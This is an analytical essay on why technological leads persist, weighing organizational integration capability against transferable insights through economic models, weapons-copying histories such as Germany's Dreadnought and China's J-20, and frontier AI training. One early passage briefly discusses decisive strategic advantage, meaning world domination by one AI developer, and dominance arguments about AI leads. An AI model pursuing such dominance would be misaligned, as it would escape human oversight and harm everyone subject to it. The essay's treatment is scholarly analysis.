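# Systems integration and organizational capability as sources of lasting technological leads

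## What counts as a lead, and two explanations for it

A technological lead is the time by which one country or organization stays ahead of its rivals in building or running a technology. Many leads are short, because rivals can read the same science, buy the same equipment and take the leader's product apart. A few have lasted for decades even though the principles were public. By the late 1950s textbooks explained how a reactor turns the heat of fission into steam, and a photograph of an American aircraft carrier shows where the catapults and arresting wires are on its flight deck. Yet very few navies have come close to matching American submarines or carriers. The usual explanation is that it is hard to build an organization that can make thousands of interdependent parts work together reliably.

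The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, which takes months on enormous clusters of chips. If these companies have a skill like a submarine builder's, rivals may need many years to acquire it, but if they have a collection of useful tricks, a paper, a leak or a few job offers could pass them on.

### Three ways to measure a lag

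When people disagree about how far behind a rival is, they are often measuring different things. The first-example lag is the time from the leader's first working example to the rival's. The parity lag is the time the rival takes to match a given level of performance after the leader reaches it. The routine-operation lag is the time from when the leader can operate the system dependably at scale to when the rival can.

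Suppose two countries develop the same new kind of jet engine. Country A runs its first engine in year 0, and Country B in year 3. A's engines last 2,000 hours between overhauls by year 5, and B's by year 17. A keeps several hundred aircraft flying on these engines with few unplanned failures from year 8, and B does so from year 28. The first-example lag is 3 years, the parity lag 12 and the routine-operation lag 20. A journalist at B's first engine test would report that the gap had nearly closed, but an airline choosing a supplier would disagree. Similarly, the Soviet Union's first nuclear submarine went to sea within four years of the first American one, but Soviet submarines took far longer to become as quiet as American ones.

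The parity lag also depends on the level chosen. If the example had used 500 hours between overhauls, the lag might have been 5 years. If the rival has not yet reached the level, the time elapsed so far is only a minimum for the lag.

None of these lags tells how long a rival would still need. In a model of a pause in AI development, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates the calendar lag (how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now) from the catch-up time (how long the follower would need if the leader stopped). The follower's progress has two sources:

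follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The last term stands for knowledge that diffuses from the leader, and Gan's δ of about 0.106 means that diffusion closes roughly a tenth of the gap each month. As the gap shrinks, the follower has less to learn from the leader and must rely on its own research. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a halted leader. Both numbers are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the model then implies that 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. If the same follower had the leader's computing power but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. The figures are illustrative, but in general a follower that can do the work alone will catch up sooner than one that has been copying,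 even when both trail by the same number of months.

The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines its subject as superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Whether one AI developer or state could gain such an advantage depends on the length of its lead relative to the pace of progress. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, estimates that a 3-year lead would be worth 30 years at the Industrial Revolution's pace if progress were 10 times as fast, and that a lead of 0.3 years would be worth the same if it were 100 times as fast. Proponents of what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the dominance doctrine expect even a small lead to become insurmountable once AI systems do AI research themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that competitors can catch up by using or stealing the leader's models.

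### Integration, capability and know-how

Systems integration means making many specialized, interdependent parts work together as one system that meets its performance and reliability targets. *Systems integration and competitive advantage* (Davies and Hobday, 2005) traces the practice to military projects of the 1940s and 1950s. Much of the difficulty comes from interactions between parts, which can cause faults that inspecting each part alone would not reveal. In a 2019 interview with Franz-Stefan Gady of *The Diplomat*, the military-technology researcher Mauro Gilli gave the example of a component that is perfect on its own but corrodes easily because of the electrochemical potential between it and its neighbor.

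An integrator does not have to make the parts. *The Economics of System Integration* (Dosi, Hobday and colleagues, 2002) quotes an industry expert who estimated that 60 to 80 percent of the value of an aircraft engine's 10,000 parts comes from outside the company that integrates them. Because engine makers have to divide up the work and coordinate the suppliers, they keep broad technical knowledge in-house, and its range has widened even as they buy more parts. Telecommunications is a partial exception because, according to Dosi and colleagues, component makers increasingly build the integration into the microelectronics. A latecomer to such an industry can buy some of the integration along with the parts.

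Organizational capability is what an organization can do reliably because of its routines, teams and experience, beyond what any one member knows. An organization demonstrates it by building five hundred equally good engines rather than just one.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and experience and have not written down, or cannot write down fully. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins documented a small, clear case by following the spread of a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Nobody Collins spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. A person who had already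 built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days.

Collins later described one of the missing details in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (2021). The connection from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, or its inductance would be too high for the laser to work. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode, but people who had only a circuit diagram put it on the bench because it was heavy, which made the connection too long.

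That detail can be stated in one sentence. Once somebody had noticed it, it became a transferable insight, meaning know-how that a competent outsider can use after hearing or reading it. Some laboratories did hold things back, but often the builders did not know which features mattered. One source laboratory gave out equations for the electrode shape and gave the impression that it had to be machined very precisely. One recipient found this impossible, while an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success. The laser was also cheap, at £500 to £2,000 for the equipment, and it spread quickly among people who talked to each other. So tacit knowledge alone does not make a lead last. A lasting lead probably requires a great many such details, spread over many people.

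Absorptive capacity is the set of existing skills, facilities and experience that a follower needs before it can use someone else's knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) introduced the term in *Absorptive Capacity* for a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that firms acquire this ability largely as a by-product of their own research and manufacturing, and that a firm that fails to invest early may shut itself out of a field later. The ability belongs to the organization, because a specialist who follows outside work is of limited use if colleagues lack the background to understand what the specialist has learned.

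### What a frontier training run involves

A frontier training run produces one of the most capable AI models of its time and takes months on thousands to hundreds of thousands of chips. The model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

To prepare for training, staff first collect text, computer code and often images, remove duplicates and junk, decide on the mixture and cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They also choose an architecture, the arrangement of layers through which the model processes its input. They test these choices on small models because a full-size run costs too much to repeat. A standard approximation for the number of operations in training is 6 × parameters × tokens, which *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026)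 uses in its analysis. For 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that comes to 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

The next stage is pretraining. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it, repeating this over the whole dataset. One chip could not do this in a human lifetime, so engineers split the model and the data across a cluster. The chips work in step and constantly exchange results, so one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others. Engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the run's complete state, so that they can resume from the latest one after a failure. If a chip fails 40 minutes after the last checkpoint and restarting takes 20 minutes, the run has lost an hour. Effective training time is the share of a run's elapsed time that remains after subtracting such losses.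 Other faults do not stop the run. A chip may return wrong numbers without an error message, or the model's error may suddenly start to climb, and staff then have to work out whether the data, the code or the hardware caused the problem.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training makes it follow instructions and carry out tasks. Developers usually train the model on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and a person, a program or another model scores the attempts. Training then makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Engineers must keep a different system running than in pretraining, with some chips producing attempts while others update the parameters.

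### The explanations and their predictions

The integration explanation is that a leader stays ahead because of an organizational capability that rivals can build only through practice. Gilli and Gilli (2018) make this case for weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, arguing that growing complexity has made imitation much harder since the days of the battleship. In the interview with Gady, they said that stolen designs may be out of date or leave out the integration process, and that kidnapping one key engineer no longer gets a country the technology. War on the Rocks quotes former US defense secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors as saying of tacit knowledge that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Money does not remove the need for experience either. Gilli and Gilli said in 2019 that China had put more than $20 billion into aircraft engines in a decade, and its most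 advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. They added that experience is quickly lost when nobody uses it.

On the competing account, a lead is a stock of transferable insights that others do not have yet. In a simple model of this kind in Kokotajlo's essay, every project produces innovations and either publishes or hoards them, and each can use its own hoard plus everything public. The project with the largest hoard is ahead, even if all the others together innovate faster. Its lead lasts as long as its secrets do, so leaks, spies, departing staff and independent rediscovery all shorten it.

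Kokotajlo also notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. The Soviet Union had to obtain uranium and build reactors and processing plants, which takes years however good the instructions are, so the delay isn't clear evidence for the integration explanation. Leaders may also be ahead because they have more money or better hardware.

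Statistical evidence from AI supports this explanation. Mertens and colleagues analyzed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and split differences in their scores on a broad knowledge and reasoning test into the effects of computing power, industry-wide technical progress, the developer and the individual model. At the frontier, computing power accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. The best model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times the computation of the best one at the start, while industry-wide technical progress contributed a factor of 7.5. However, developers differed in efficiency, most visibly among smaller models.

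The accounts predict different things:

| Question | Integration capability | Transferable insights | Money or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a published recipe suffice? | No, those who follow it get poor or unreliable results | Yes, for a competent outsider | Yes, for anyone who can afford the equipment |
| Do well-funded entrants fail? | Often, or they need years of practice | Seldom, once they have the know-how | Seldom, results follow spending |
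| Does unused skill decay? | Yes, as teams disperse | Little, if someone wrote it down | No, if the equipment survives |
| Does hiring a few people close the gap? | No, though a whole team might | Yes | No |
| How long do lags last? | Years to decades, longest for routine operation | Until the insight leaks or someone rediscovers it, often months | Until the rival buys or builds the equipment |

These tests are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. A transferable insight works only for a *competent* outsider, and competence depends partly on absorptive capacity. If an experienced AI company reproduces a rival's method within weeks, the insight clearly transferred, but the company may already have spent years learning to run large clusters. A newcomer's attempt to use the same method is a better test of whether the method is enough.

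Computing power is also hard to separate from integration. The statistical analysis counts the computation that went into a finished model, and a developer can complete a very large computation only if it can keep a very large cluster working. Some of what looks like an advantage in hardware could therefore be an advantage in integration. The developer effects do not separate the two explanations either, because Mertens and colleagues include datasets, fine-tuning methods and engineering excellence in the same category. Telling the explanations apart requires examples of developers that had plenty of chips and still fell short, or that had few and kept up.

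## Theory of why complex systems are hard to copy

If the integration explanation is right, a rival can study the leader's product, buy similar parts, hire capable engineers and still fail to match it. Economists and management scholars have proposed several mechanisms that would produce this result. The mechanisms differ in how long they would make a lead last and what would shorten it.

### Knowledge of how the parts fit together

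*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge behind a product. Component knowledge is about each part, such as the motor or the blade of a room fan. Architectural knowledge is about how the parts work together, such as how large a motor a given blade needs. Early in an industry's life, engineers experiment with both the parts and their arrangement. Once the industry settles on a standard design, they stop reconsidering the arrangement and refine the parts.

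Architectural knowledge becomes part of how an organization works. A fan maker's motor and blade designers may share a supervisor and meet every week because those two parts interact. Engineers also learn which information from other groups they can ignore and which fixes to try first. A rival who takes the fan apart will find none of this, and the engineers may be unable to explain it. For example, one carmaker's engineers had normal methods for designing engine hoods that had always worked with ordinary steel, although no one knew quite why. When they used those methods in the 1970s to design a hood in a new, lighter steel, it resonated with the engine in tests.

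Henderson and Clark tested their idea on makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that position a patterned mask over a silicon wafer and shine light through the mask to print circuits. They gathered data on every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed over a hundred people. In the first machines the mask touched the wafer, which could damage the mask. Kasper Instruments, which had about half the market in 1973, added a mode that held the mask slightly above the wafer. In this mode the mechanism that sets the gap has to be very accurate, and its accuracy depends on how it connects to the rest of the machine. Kasper only slightly modified its old mechanism. When customers complained, it mostly blamed errors in wafer processing, which had been the main source of trouble with its earlier machines. Canon then introduced an aligner with a redesigned gap mechanism, and a Kasper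 team that examined it called it "merely a copy" of their own. Canon made 67 percent of sales in that generation of machines, and Kasper made 8 percent.

Kasper's engineers were skilled and had the better machine to examine, but they still could not see why it was better. That fits the integration explanation, except that here the established firm failed and the newcomer succeeded. The industry went through four changes of architecture, and a new entrant took the lead each time. Architectural knowledge seems to protect a leader only while the architecture stays the same. Henderson and Clark chose this industry partly because it offered several such episodes, so their study cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

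*Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm* (Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt, 2001) uses the history of engine control systems to explain why aircraft engine makers keep up with technologies they outsource. The technologies in an engine advance at different rates, so a part that was adequate last year may now limit the parts around it. Parts also interact in ways that nobody predicted. A company that understood only the parts it made would struggle to tell which supplier had to change what. A follower that buys every part on the open market therefore still lacks the knowledge to coordinate its suppliers.

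### Causal ambiguity

In *Uncertain Imitability*, Lippman and Rumelt (1982) proposed that causal ambiguity explains why some firms stay more profitable than others even when there are many small competitors and none can influence prices. Causal ambiguity means that people cannot tell exactly which actions led to which results. In their model, firms enter the industry one after another, and no firm can know beforehand how efficient it will be.

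Suppose a plant costs $10 million to build. One plant in five turns out well and earns $40 million over its life, and the other four earn nothing. The successful owners quadruple their money, but a newcomer can expect to earn only $8 million on a $10 million investment, so nobody else enters. The successful firms keep their position without patents or economies of scale. They may also have no special skill, because in this model a lasting lead can begin with luck.

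In *Causal ambiguity*, Reed and DeFillippi point out that Lippman and Rumelt did not identify where the ambiguity comes from. They suggested in 1990 that it arises when a firm's skills are tacit, complex or specific to that firm. Which of these is the source affects how long a lead lasts. Someone may eventually write down a tacit detail, as happened with the short capacitor connection in Collins's laser, but writing things down helps less when the difficulty comes from thousands of interactions.

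### Why doubling the spending does not halve the time

Some of what a follower needs is not for sale. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, gave the examples of a reputation for quality, the loyalty of dealers and the ability to do research (as opposed to a particular technology), all of which a firm has to build up over time. They compared research know-how to the water in a bathtub. Spending is the flow from the tap, and know-how that goes out of date leaks through a hole. A firm can increase its spending at once, but its stock of know-how rises slowly.

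Opening the tap twice as far also does not double the useful flow. Dierickx and Cool called this effect time compression diseconomies: steady research spending over a given period adds more know-how than twice the spending over half the period. They cited studies from the 1960s that had found this for crash research programs. A simple formula shows how it could work:

know-how gained = √(annual spending) × years

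Suppose, for illustration, that yearly progress grows with the square root of the annual budget. Doubling the annual budget then raises the yearly gain by only 41 percent and shortens a ten-year program to about seven years. To finish in five years, the follower must quadruple the annual budget, which doubles the total cost. The actual penalty could be milder or harsher. *Diseconomies of Time Compression* (Costa, Cool and Dierickx, 2018) traced its size partly to cycle time and to limits on how much an organization can absorb at once. If engineers must run a turbine blade for a year to see how it wears, more money lets them run more blades, but they still wait a year for the first result.

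A leader may also gain because existing know-how can make new know-how easier to acquire, and because one asset can help build another. A firm with few service technicians, for example, hears fewer of its customers' complaints and so learns more slowly. But know-how decays, which narrows a lead unless the leader can maintain its know-how more cheaply than the follower can build its own.

Dierickx and Cool added that many assets have none of these properties, and that a rival can sometimes find a substitute for an asset. Canon designed copiers that needed little servicing, which made part of Xerox's service network obsolete. Xerox had invented the core technologies, but according to Henderson and Clark it took almost eight years to bring out a competitive small copier.

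### Interacting decisions

*Imitation of Complex Strategies* (Rivkin, 2000) models a strategy as N decisions, each of which interacts with K others. The model has no patents, scarce resources or threats of retaliation, so any difficulty in copying comes from the strategy's complexity alone.

The standard version comes from evolutionary biology. Each of the N decisions has two options. A decision's contribution to performance depends on the option chosen for it and for K other decisions. For each combination of these options, the modeler sets the contribution to a random number between 0 and 1. The firm's performance is the average of the N contributions.

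If K is 0, a follower can try each decision both ways, keep the better option and end up with the best possible strategy. This method can fail when decisions interact. Suppose that performance is 6 with two old settings, 4 if only the first changes, 5 if only the second changes and 9 if both change. A follower that changes one setting at a time will see performance fall, change back and stay at 6. This position is a local peak, and more interactions create more low peaks where a follower can get stuck. Checking every combination is infeasible, since 100 two-way decisions have about 10³⁰ combinations. Rivkin showed that finding the best strategy is intractable in the sense of NP-completeness, which means that no one knows a method that stays fast as N grows.

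The follower can try to copy the leader's whole strategy instead, but small errors may do serious damage. A decision contributes what it did for the leader only if the follower has correctly copied that decision and the K others that affect it. If the follower gets each decision right with probability 0.9, the expected share of contributions that match the leader's is 0.9^(K+1), which is 90 percent for K = 0, 53 percent for K = 5, 31 percent for K = 10 and 11 percent for K = 20. A single error among 100 decisions changes one contribution when K is 0 and an average of 21 when K is 20. The changed contributions take values that the leader never selected, and most of the leader's advantage is lost with them.

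The same complexity can make it hard for a leader to repeat its own success at a new site. Rivkin (2001), in *Reproducing knowledge*, found that simple strategies are easy for everyone to reproduce and very intricate ones are hard for everyone. A leader gains most at moderate complexity, where its better information lets it reproduce its own work while rivals fail. A builder that can launch one good submarine after another may have a strategy of this moderate complexity.

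Because the model uses random numbers, it probably makes engineering look harder than it is. Engineers can use physics to predict many interactions without trying every combination, and an experienced team can often guess which part of a design a change will affect.

### When every task has to go right

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, described production in which a mistake in any task can ruin the product. The name comes from the rubber seals that malfunctioned in the cold and caused the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of other components. Kremer's production function is:

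expected output = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here k is the amount of capital, α measures how strongly output responds to it, n is the number of tasks, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when every task goes perfectly. Each q is the quality of one task, which Kremer defined as the expected share of the product's maximum value that remains after a worker does that task. A worker who does the job perfectly 95 percent of the time and otherwise makes the product worthless has a q of 0.95.

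Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, small differences in quality lead to large differences in the product's value. With 100 tasks each done at a quality of 0.99, the product keeps 37 percent of its maximum value on average, compared with 13 percent at 0.98. Adding people cannot make up for lower quality, since two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one under this production function.

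Hiring one excellent worker does not help much either. If a single task in the weaker organization is done perfectly, the expected value rises only from 13.3 to 13.5 percent. Good workers are worth most where their colleagues are also good, so in Kremer's model the best workers end up together. If real labor markets work this way, a follower will struggle to attract the leader's workers and will get less from the few it hires.

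The model also complicates the comparison with money and hardware, because skilled teams waste less of the equipment's time and firms therefore give them more of it. An organization may have the most capital because it is the most reliable. Kremer cited a study of early twentieth-century cotton mills in which one New England worker did as much work as 1.5 British or almost six Japanese workers with the same equipment. Equal hardware therefore need not bring equal output, though many things other than multiplying mistakes could explain the difference.

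Kremer assumed that workers make mistakes independently. In practice, one misunderstanding may cause ten errors at once, and a product is more likely to be flawless if it faces that one risk than if it faces ten separate ones. Backup systems also help, because the product can then survive a single failure. Inspection between stages limits the damage too. Kremer's example was Rembrandt's workshop, where assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable.

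### How testing changes the odds

Suppose an imitator must make 100 choices correctly and gets each one right with probability 0.9. If it can test each choice separately, it needs an average of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, attempts per choice, which is about 111 tests for the whole system.

Now suppose that the imitator can test only the complete system, learns only whether it passes or fails, and makes all 100 choices afresh after each failure. The probability that a trial succeeds is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027. The expected number of trials is one divided by that, or about 38,000. At one trial a month, this would take more than 3,000 years.

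The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Each choice has the same chance of being right, and errors are independent.
- Only a system with no errors passes.
- A choice that passes a test alone also works in the complete system.
- The imitator learns nothing from a failure.

The last assumption is the least realistic, and relaxing it greatly reduces the number of trials needed. If each failed trial reveals one wrong choice, and the imitator replaces only that choice (again with a 0.9 chance of getting it right), it will make about 11 wrong guesses on average. Each causes one failed trial, so the expected number of trials, including the final successful one, is about 12. If each failure reveals *all* the wrong choices, the average falls below three.

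Dividing the system into parts also helps the imitator. With ten groups of ten choices, each group has a 35 percent chance of being entirely right, so it needs 2.9 attempts on average, even if the imitator starts the group over after each failure.

| What the imitator can test | What a failure reveals | Expected number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| One choice at a time | That the choice is wrong | 111 small tests |
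| Ten choices at a time | Only that something in the group is wrong | 29 group tests |
| Fifty choices at a time | Only that something in the group is wrong | 388 group tests |
| The complete system | Only that something is wrong | About 38,000 full trials |
| The complete system | One wrong choice | About 12 full trials |
| The complete system | Every wrong choice | About 3 full trials |

Experience also reduces the number of trials an imitator needs, because it makes each choice more likely to be right. Even without any diagnosis, an imitator that gets each choice right with probability 0.99 needs fewer than three full trials on average, compared with tens of thousands at 0.9. Personal contact may have helped the laboratories in Collins's study partly because they started with fewer errors and could ask someone what had gone wrong.

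How long a follower needs also depends on the length of each trial. Twelve one-day trials take less than two weeks, while twelve one-year trials take more than a decade. Cheap partial tests shorten a lag by reducing the number of full trials and letting people work on many problems at once. AI developers' experiments on small models are partial tests of this kind, if the results hold at full size.

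### Modular designs

A modular design groups the parts that interact strongly into modules and keeps the connections between modules few and well specified. Both a firm's engineers and its rivals can then improve or test one module without disturbing the others. Ethiraj, Levinthal and Roy (2008), in *The Dual Role of Modularity*, measured the effect with a variant of Rivkin's model.

A simulation modeled 100 firms, each with 24 decisions in four modules and 120 interactions between decisions. In the modular design, all the interactions were inside modules. In the nearly modular design, three of the 120 ran between modules, and in the non-modular design, the interactions were placed at random. For 100 periods, the firms tried to improve by changing one decision at a time within each module. Then the weakest firms began to copy modules from the strongest.

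In the modular design, imitators caught up with the leaders within 225 periods of copying. In the nearly modular design, part of the gap remained permanently, although only three interactions had moved. The firms differed in how they linked their modules, and the imitators had copied the modules without the links. When they could copy the links too, the gap almost vanished. In the non-modular design, copying made the imitators worse, and they stayed behind even when they could copy links perfectly.

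That last result depends on how the imitators made decisions. They judged one module at a time and kept any of their own that scored higher than the leader's, even if it fitted badly with what they had copied. When they instead copied perfectly but at random, without this judgment, the gap eventually closed in all three designs. With a 10 percent copying error, some of the gap survived even in the modular design, although an imitator with only one wrong decision could usually find and correct it later.

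Modularity also helps the leader. In the simulation, modular and nearly modular firms improved far more than non-modular ones before any copying began, and Pil and Cohen argue that modular designs make an innovator's search faster and more reliable. A follower may thus copy each version sooner and still face a leader that keeps improving. Modularity may have both helped and hurt IBM. It sped up the development of new designs for the System/360 computers, but it also let other companies sell compatible devices that plugged into them. IBM's dominance in hardware began to decline at around the same time, and Ethiraj and colleagues conjecture that the two were connected.

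Brusoni and Prencipe (2001) argue that even a modular product needs an integrator, a company that manages the suppliers, because standard interfaces do not coordinate them automatically.

These models provide no way to place a real technology on their scales. Nobody has counted the interacting decisions in a nuclear submarine, and an outsider cannot observe the probability that a shipyard's next weld or pump will be good enough. The predictions are also extremely sensitive to such numbers, ranging from three trials to 38,000. It is easier to find out whether serious faults appeared only when the whole system ran, how long each full trial took, and whether engineers could locate the cause of a failure. Histories of particular technologies often record these things.

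## Comparative studies of states copying rivals' weapons

States have strong reasons to copy a rival's best weapons and sometimes spend enormous sums trying. Their successes and failures are evidence of whether complexity protects a technological lead. Political scientists have compared how states adopt new ways of fighting and how they try to match particular ships and aircraft.

### Money and organizational change

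In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) tried to explain why some military innovations spread widely and others do not. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory has two variables. Financial intensity is how much money an innovation requires. Organizational capital is what a military needs to change how it works, and some innovations require far more of it than others. A state that cannot meet both requirements may ally with one that can, or look for another way to counter the innovation.

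A highly capable organization can still have little organizational capital. A navy that has run battleships dependably for fifty years may find it harder to reorganize around something new than a young navy would. Horowitz drew partly on Rebecca Henderson's research on photolithography, the industry in which Kasper misjudged Canon's new machine because of its experience with its own older ones.

Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require little reorganization, and even a crude bomb gives a state enormous power. Horowitz argued that the cost had kept many states from building them, and that it would fall as information and experienced scientists spread. Many states that could have built them relied on an alliance with the United States instead. Carrier warfare requires both money and reorganization, and most navies preferred to threaten carriers with submarines and missiles. So for nuclear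 weapons, the lag that matters most is the time a rival takes to build its first bomb, while a navy with one carrier and no practice using it has gained much less.

The theory also covers terrorist groups, which gave Horowitz enough cases for a statistical test. Al-Qaeda adopted suicide bombing, while older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not. Horowitz used age to measure the organizational capital of 233 groups, expecting older groups to be more rigid, and found that younger groups were more likely to adopt the tactic. But Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz's "Adoption Capacity and the Spread of Suicide Bombing"*, pointed out that Horowitz had calculated age by subtracting the founding year from 2006, whether or not the group still existed. A group that formed in 1983 and lasted one year counted as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that used suicide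 attacks, 18 had formed after September 11, 2001, so the result may show only that recent groups had more examples to imitate. Horowitz replied that what matters is whether a group formed before or after the tactic first appeared, which the study dated to 1981.

Gilli and Gilli also objected that the test treats every group that did not use suicide bombing as unable to use it. They added a rough measure of how much each group had to gain from the tactic, based on how many armored vehicles its enemy had per soldier. The theory's key variable then fell short of statistical significance in seven of nine models. Horowitz answered that armored vehicles have little to do with the police stations and bases that suicide bombers attack, and Gilli and Gilli conceded that the measure was imperfect.

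Counting the navies that have carriers raises the same problem, since it does not show whether a navy without them is unable to run them or does not want them. Cases in which a state clearly tried to match a rival are more informative.

### Why copying may have become harder

Gilli and Gilli dispute, at least for modern weapons, Horowitz's claim that specific technologies are not difficult to copy. In their view, a state gains from imitation only if it can fairly easily acquire the skills and facilities for using foreign know-how, and if that know-how reaches it fairly easily and quickly. If either condition fails, copying may take about as long and cost about as much as inventing. They argue that growing complexity has undermined both conditions.

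A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Software grew even faster, from about 1,000 lines in the F-4 Phantom II of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015. If every part could interfere with every other, an aircraft with 500 parts would have about 125,000 pairs that could interfere, and one with 300,000 parts would have 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, partly because designers use modules to limit interactions, so the real increase in difficulty must be much smaller. But the counts leave out how precise each part has to be. On the F-117, the first American stealth fighter, three screw heads that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch could make the aircraft visible to radar.

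In the early twentieth century, military and civilian production had so much in common that carmakers could build aircraft in the First World War with the machines and skills they already had. Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting. Modern weapons need much more specialized skills, tools and test facilities. When Lockheed built the SR-71, a reconnaissance aircraft that flew at three times the speed of sound, friction heated its body to more than 600°F, so the company had to develop special fuel, sealants, wiring, plastics and manufacturing tools. A follower without similar skills and equipment, known as absorptive capacity, cannot do much with a blueprint. Soviet spies, for instance, obtained information on how to make quiet American submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools were not accurate enough to make them.

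Gilli and Gilli argue that the second condition fails because the know-how is largely tacit and spread over too many people. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. Kelly Johnson, who had led the design of the SR-71, believed that the F-117 would never fly because its shape was so inefficient. He would have been right without software that constantly adjusted the controls. Dozens of people had worked on computer-assisted flight control for more than twenty years before Lockheed adapted it to the F-117. A rival that had recruited Johnson, one of the world's best aircraft designers, would still have lacked the flight-control expertise that the F-117 needed.

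Computer simulation does not always replace this experience. While developing the F/A-18 Hornet fighter, engineers ran into a problem that their computer models had failed to predict and did little to help solve. They had to find the answer through extensive ground and flight tests.

### The *Dreadnought* and the F-22

Gilli and Gilli tested their argument on attempts to copy two weapons, the battleship HMS *Dreadnought* and the F-22 stealth fighter. Britain commissioned *Dreadnought* in 1906 with steam turbines and a main armament of only big guns. It had the firepower of two or three earlier battleships, which made every existing fleet obsolete. The F-22, which the United States commissioned in 2005, could fly efficiently at supersonic speed and combine data from many sensors into one picture for the pilot.

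Germany seemed badly placed to copy the *Dreadnought*. It had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval program, opposed bigger ships because their cost might lose him political support. The navy ignored intelligence about the British design and halted research on turbines, long-range guns and the instruments for aiming them. Although the navy had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903, its yards worked on obsolete designs until late 1905.

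Germany nevertheless caught up within three to five years. By 1910–11, even German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines. Krupp's 6-inch armor protected a ship about as well as 8-inch armor from a leading British maker, and German rangefinders became at least as good as British ones. At Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets. Neither side had a large advantage in gunnery, although hit rates are only a rough measure of the technology because they also depend on visibility, range and training.

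China had far more help. Hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in intrusions in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained the wreck of an F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999. Israel had provided know-how for an earlier generation of fighters, and Russian experts trained Chinese workers to assemble the Su-27. China began developing a stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s and put it into service in 2017.

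Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 inferior to the F-22 in several ways. It was easier to detect from the sides and rear, and also from the front because of two small extra wings that help stabilize it. The first aircraft used weaker engines because the intended ones were not ready. Chinese media also reported that the flight-control software still had problems.

China had struggled with simpler aircraft too. In 2004 it broke its license agreement with Russia and began to make its own version of the Su-27. At one point the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flight hours, compared with every 400 for the Russian aircraft's engines.

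| | Germany and the *Dreadnought* | China and the F-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's weapon enters service | 1906 | 2005 |
| Follower's experience | Slightly more than a decade of building warships | Production of 1950s and 1960s Soviet designs, and assembly of newer foreign aircraft |
| Access to the leader's know-how | Limited, and partly ignored | Stolen designs, a crashed stealth aircraft and many foreign partners |
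| Growth of the follower's economy | 88 percent, 1890–1916 | 3,092 percent, 1991–2017 |
| Growth of its military spending | Doubled | Rose about tenfold |
| Result according to Gilli and Gilli | Equal or better ships in three to five years | Still behind after about twenty years of work |

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli call the comparison of Germany and China a hard test of their theory because almost everything except complexity favored China. If globalization and espionage made copying easy, China should have caught up quickly and Germany slowly, but the opposite happened. In the interview with Gady, Mauro Gilli said the most common objection came from political scientists, who held that a state with enough political will succeeds. He replied that some production techniques take very long experience to master, however much a state wants them.

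### What the comparison leaves open

Gilli and Gilli measure the two lags from different starting points, counting Germany's three to five years from the *Dreadnought* but China's twenty from the start of its own program. The J-20 entered service twelve years after the F-22. Britain designed and built the *Dreadnought* in about two years, whereas the F-22 took about twenty. When every project takes decades, lags will be long even if copying is no harder, relative to inventing, than it used to be. As a share of the leader's development time, Germany's lag was no shorter than China's. Gilli and Gilli could answer that Britain drew on five decades of experience in building the *Dreadnought* and that Germany had much less. That is true, but the difference in experience is hard to measure in the same units.

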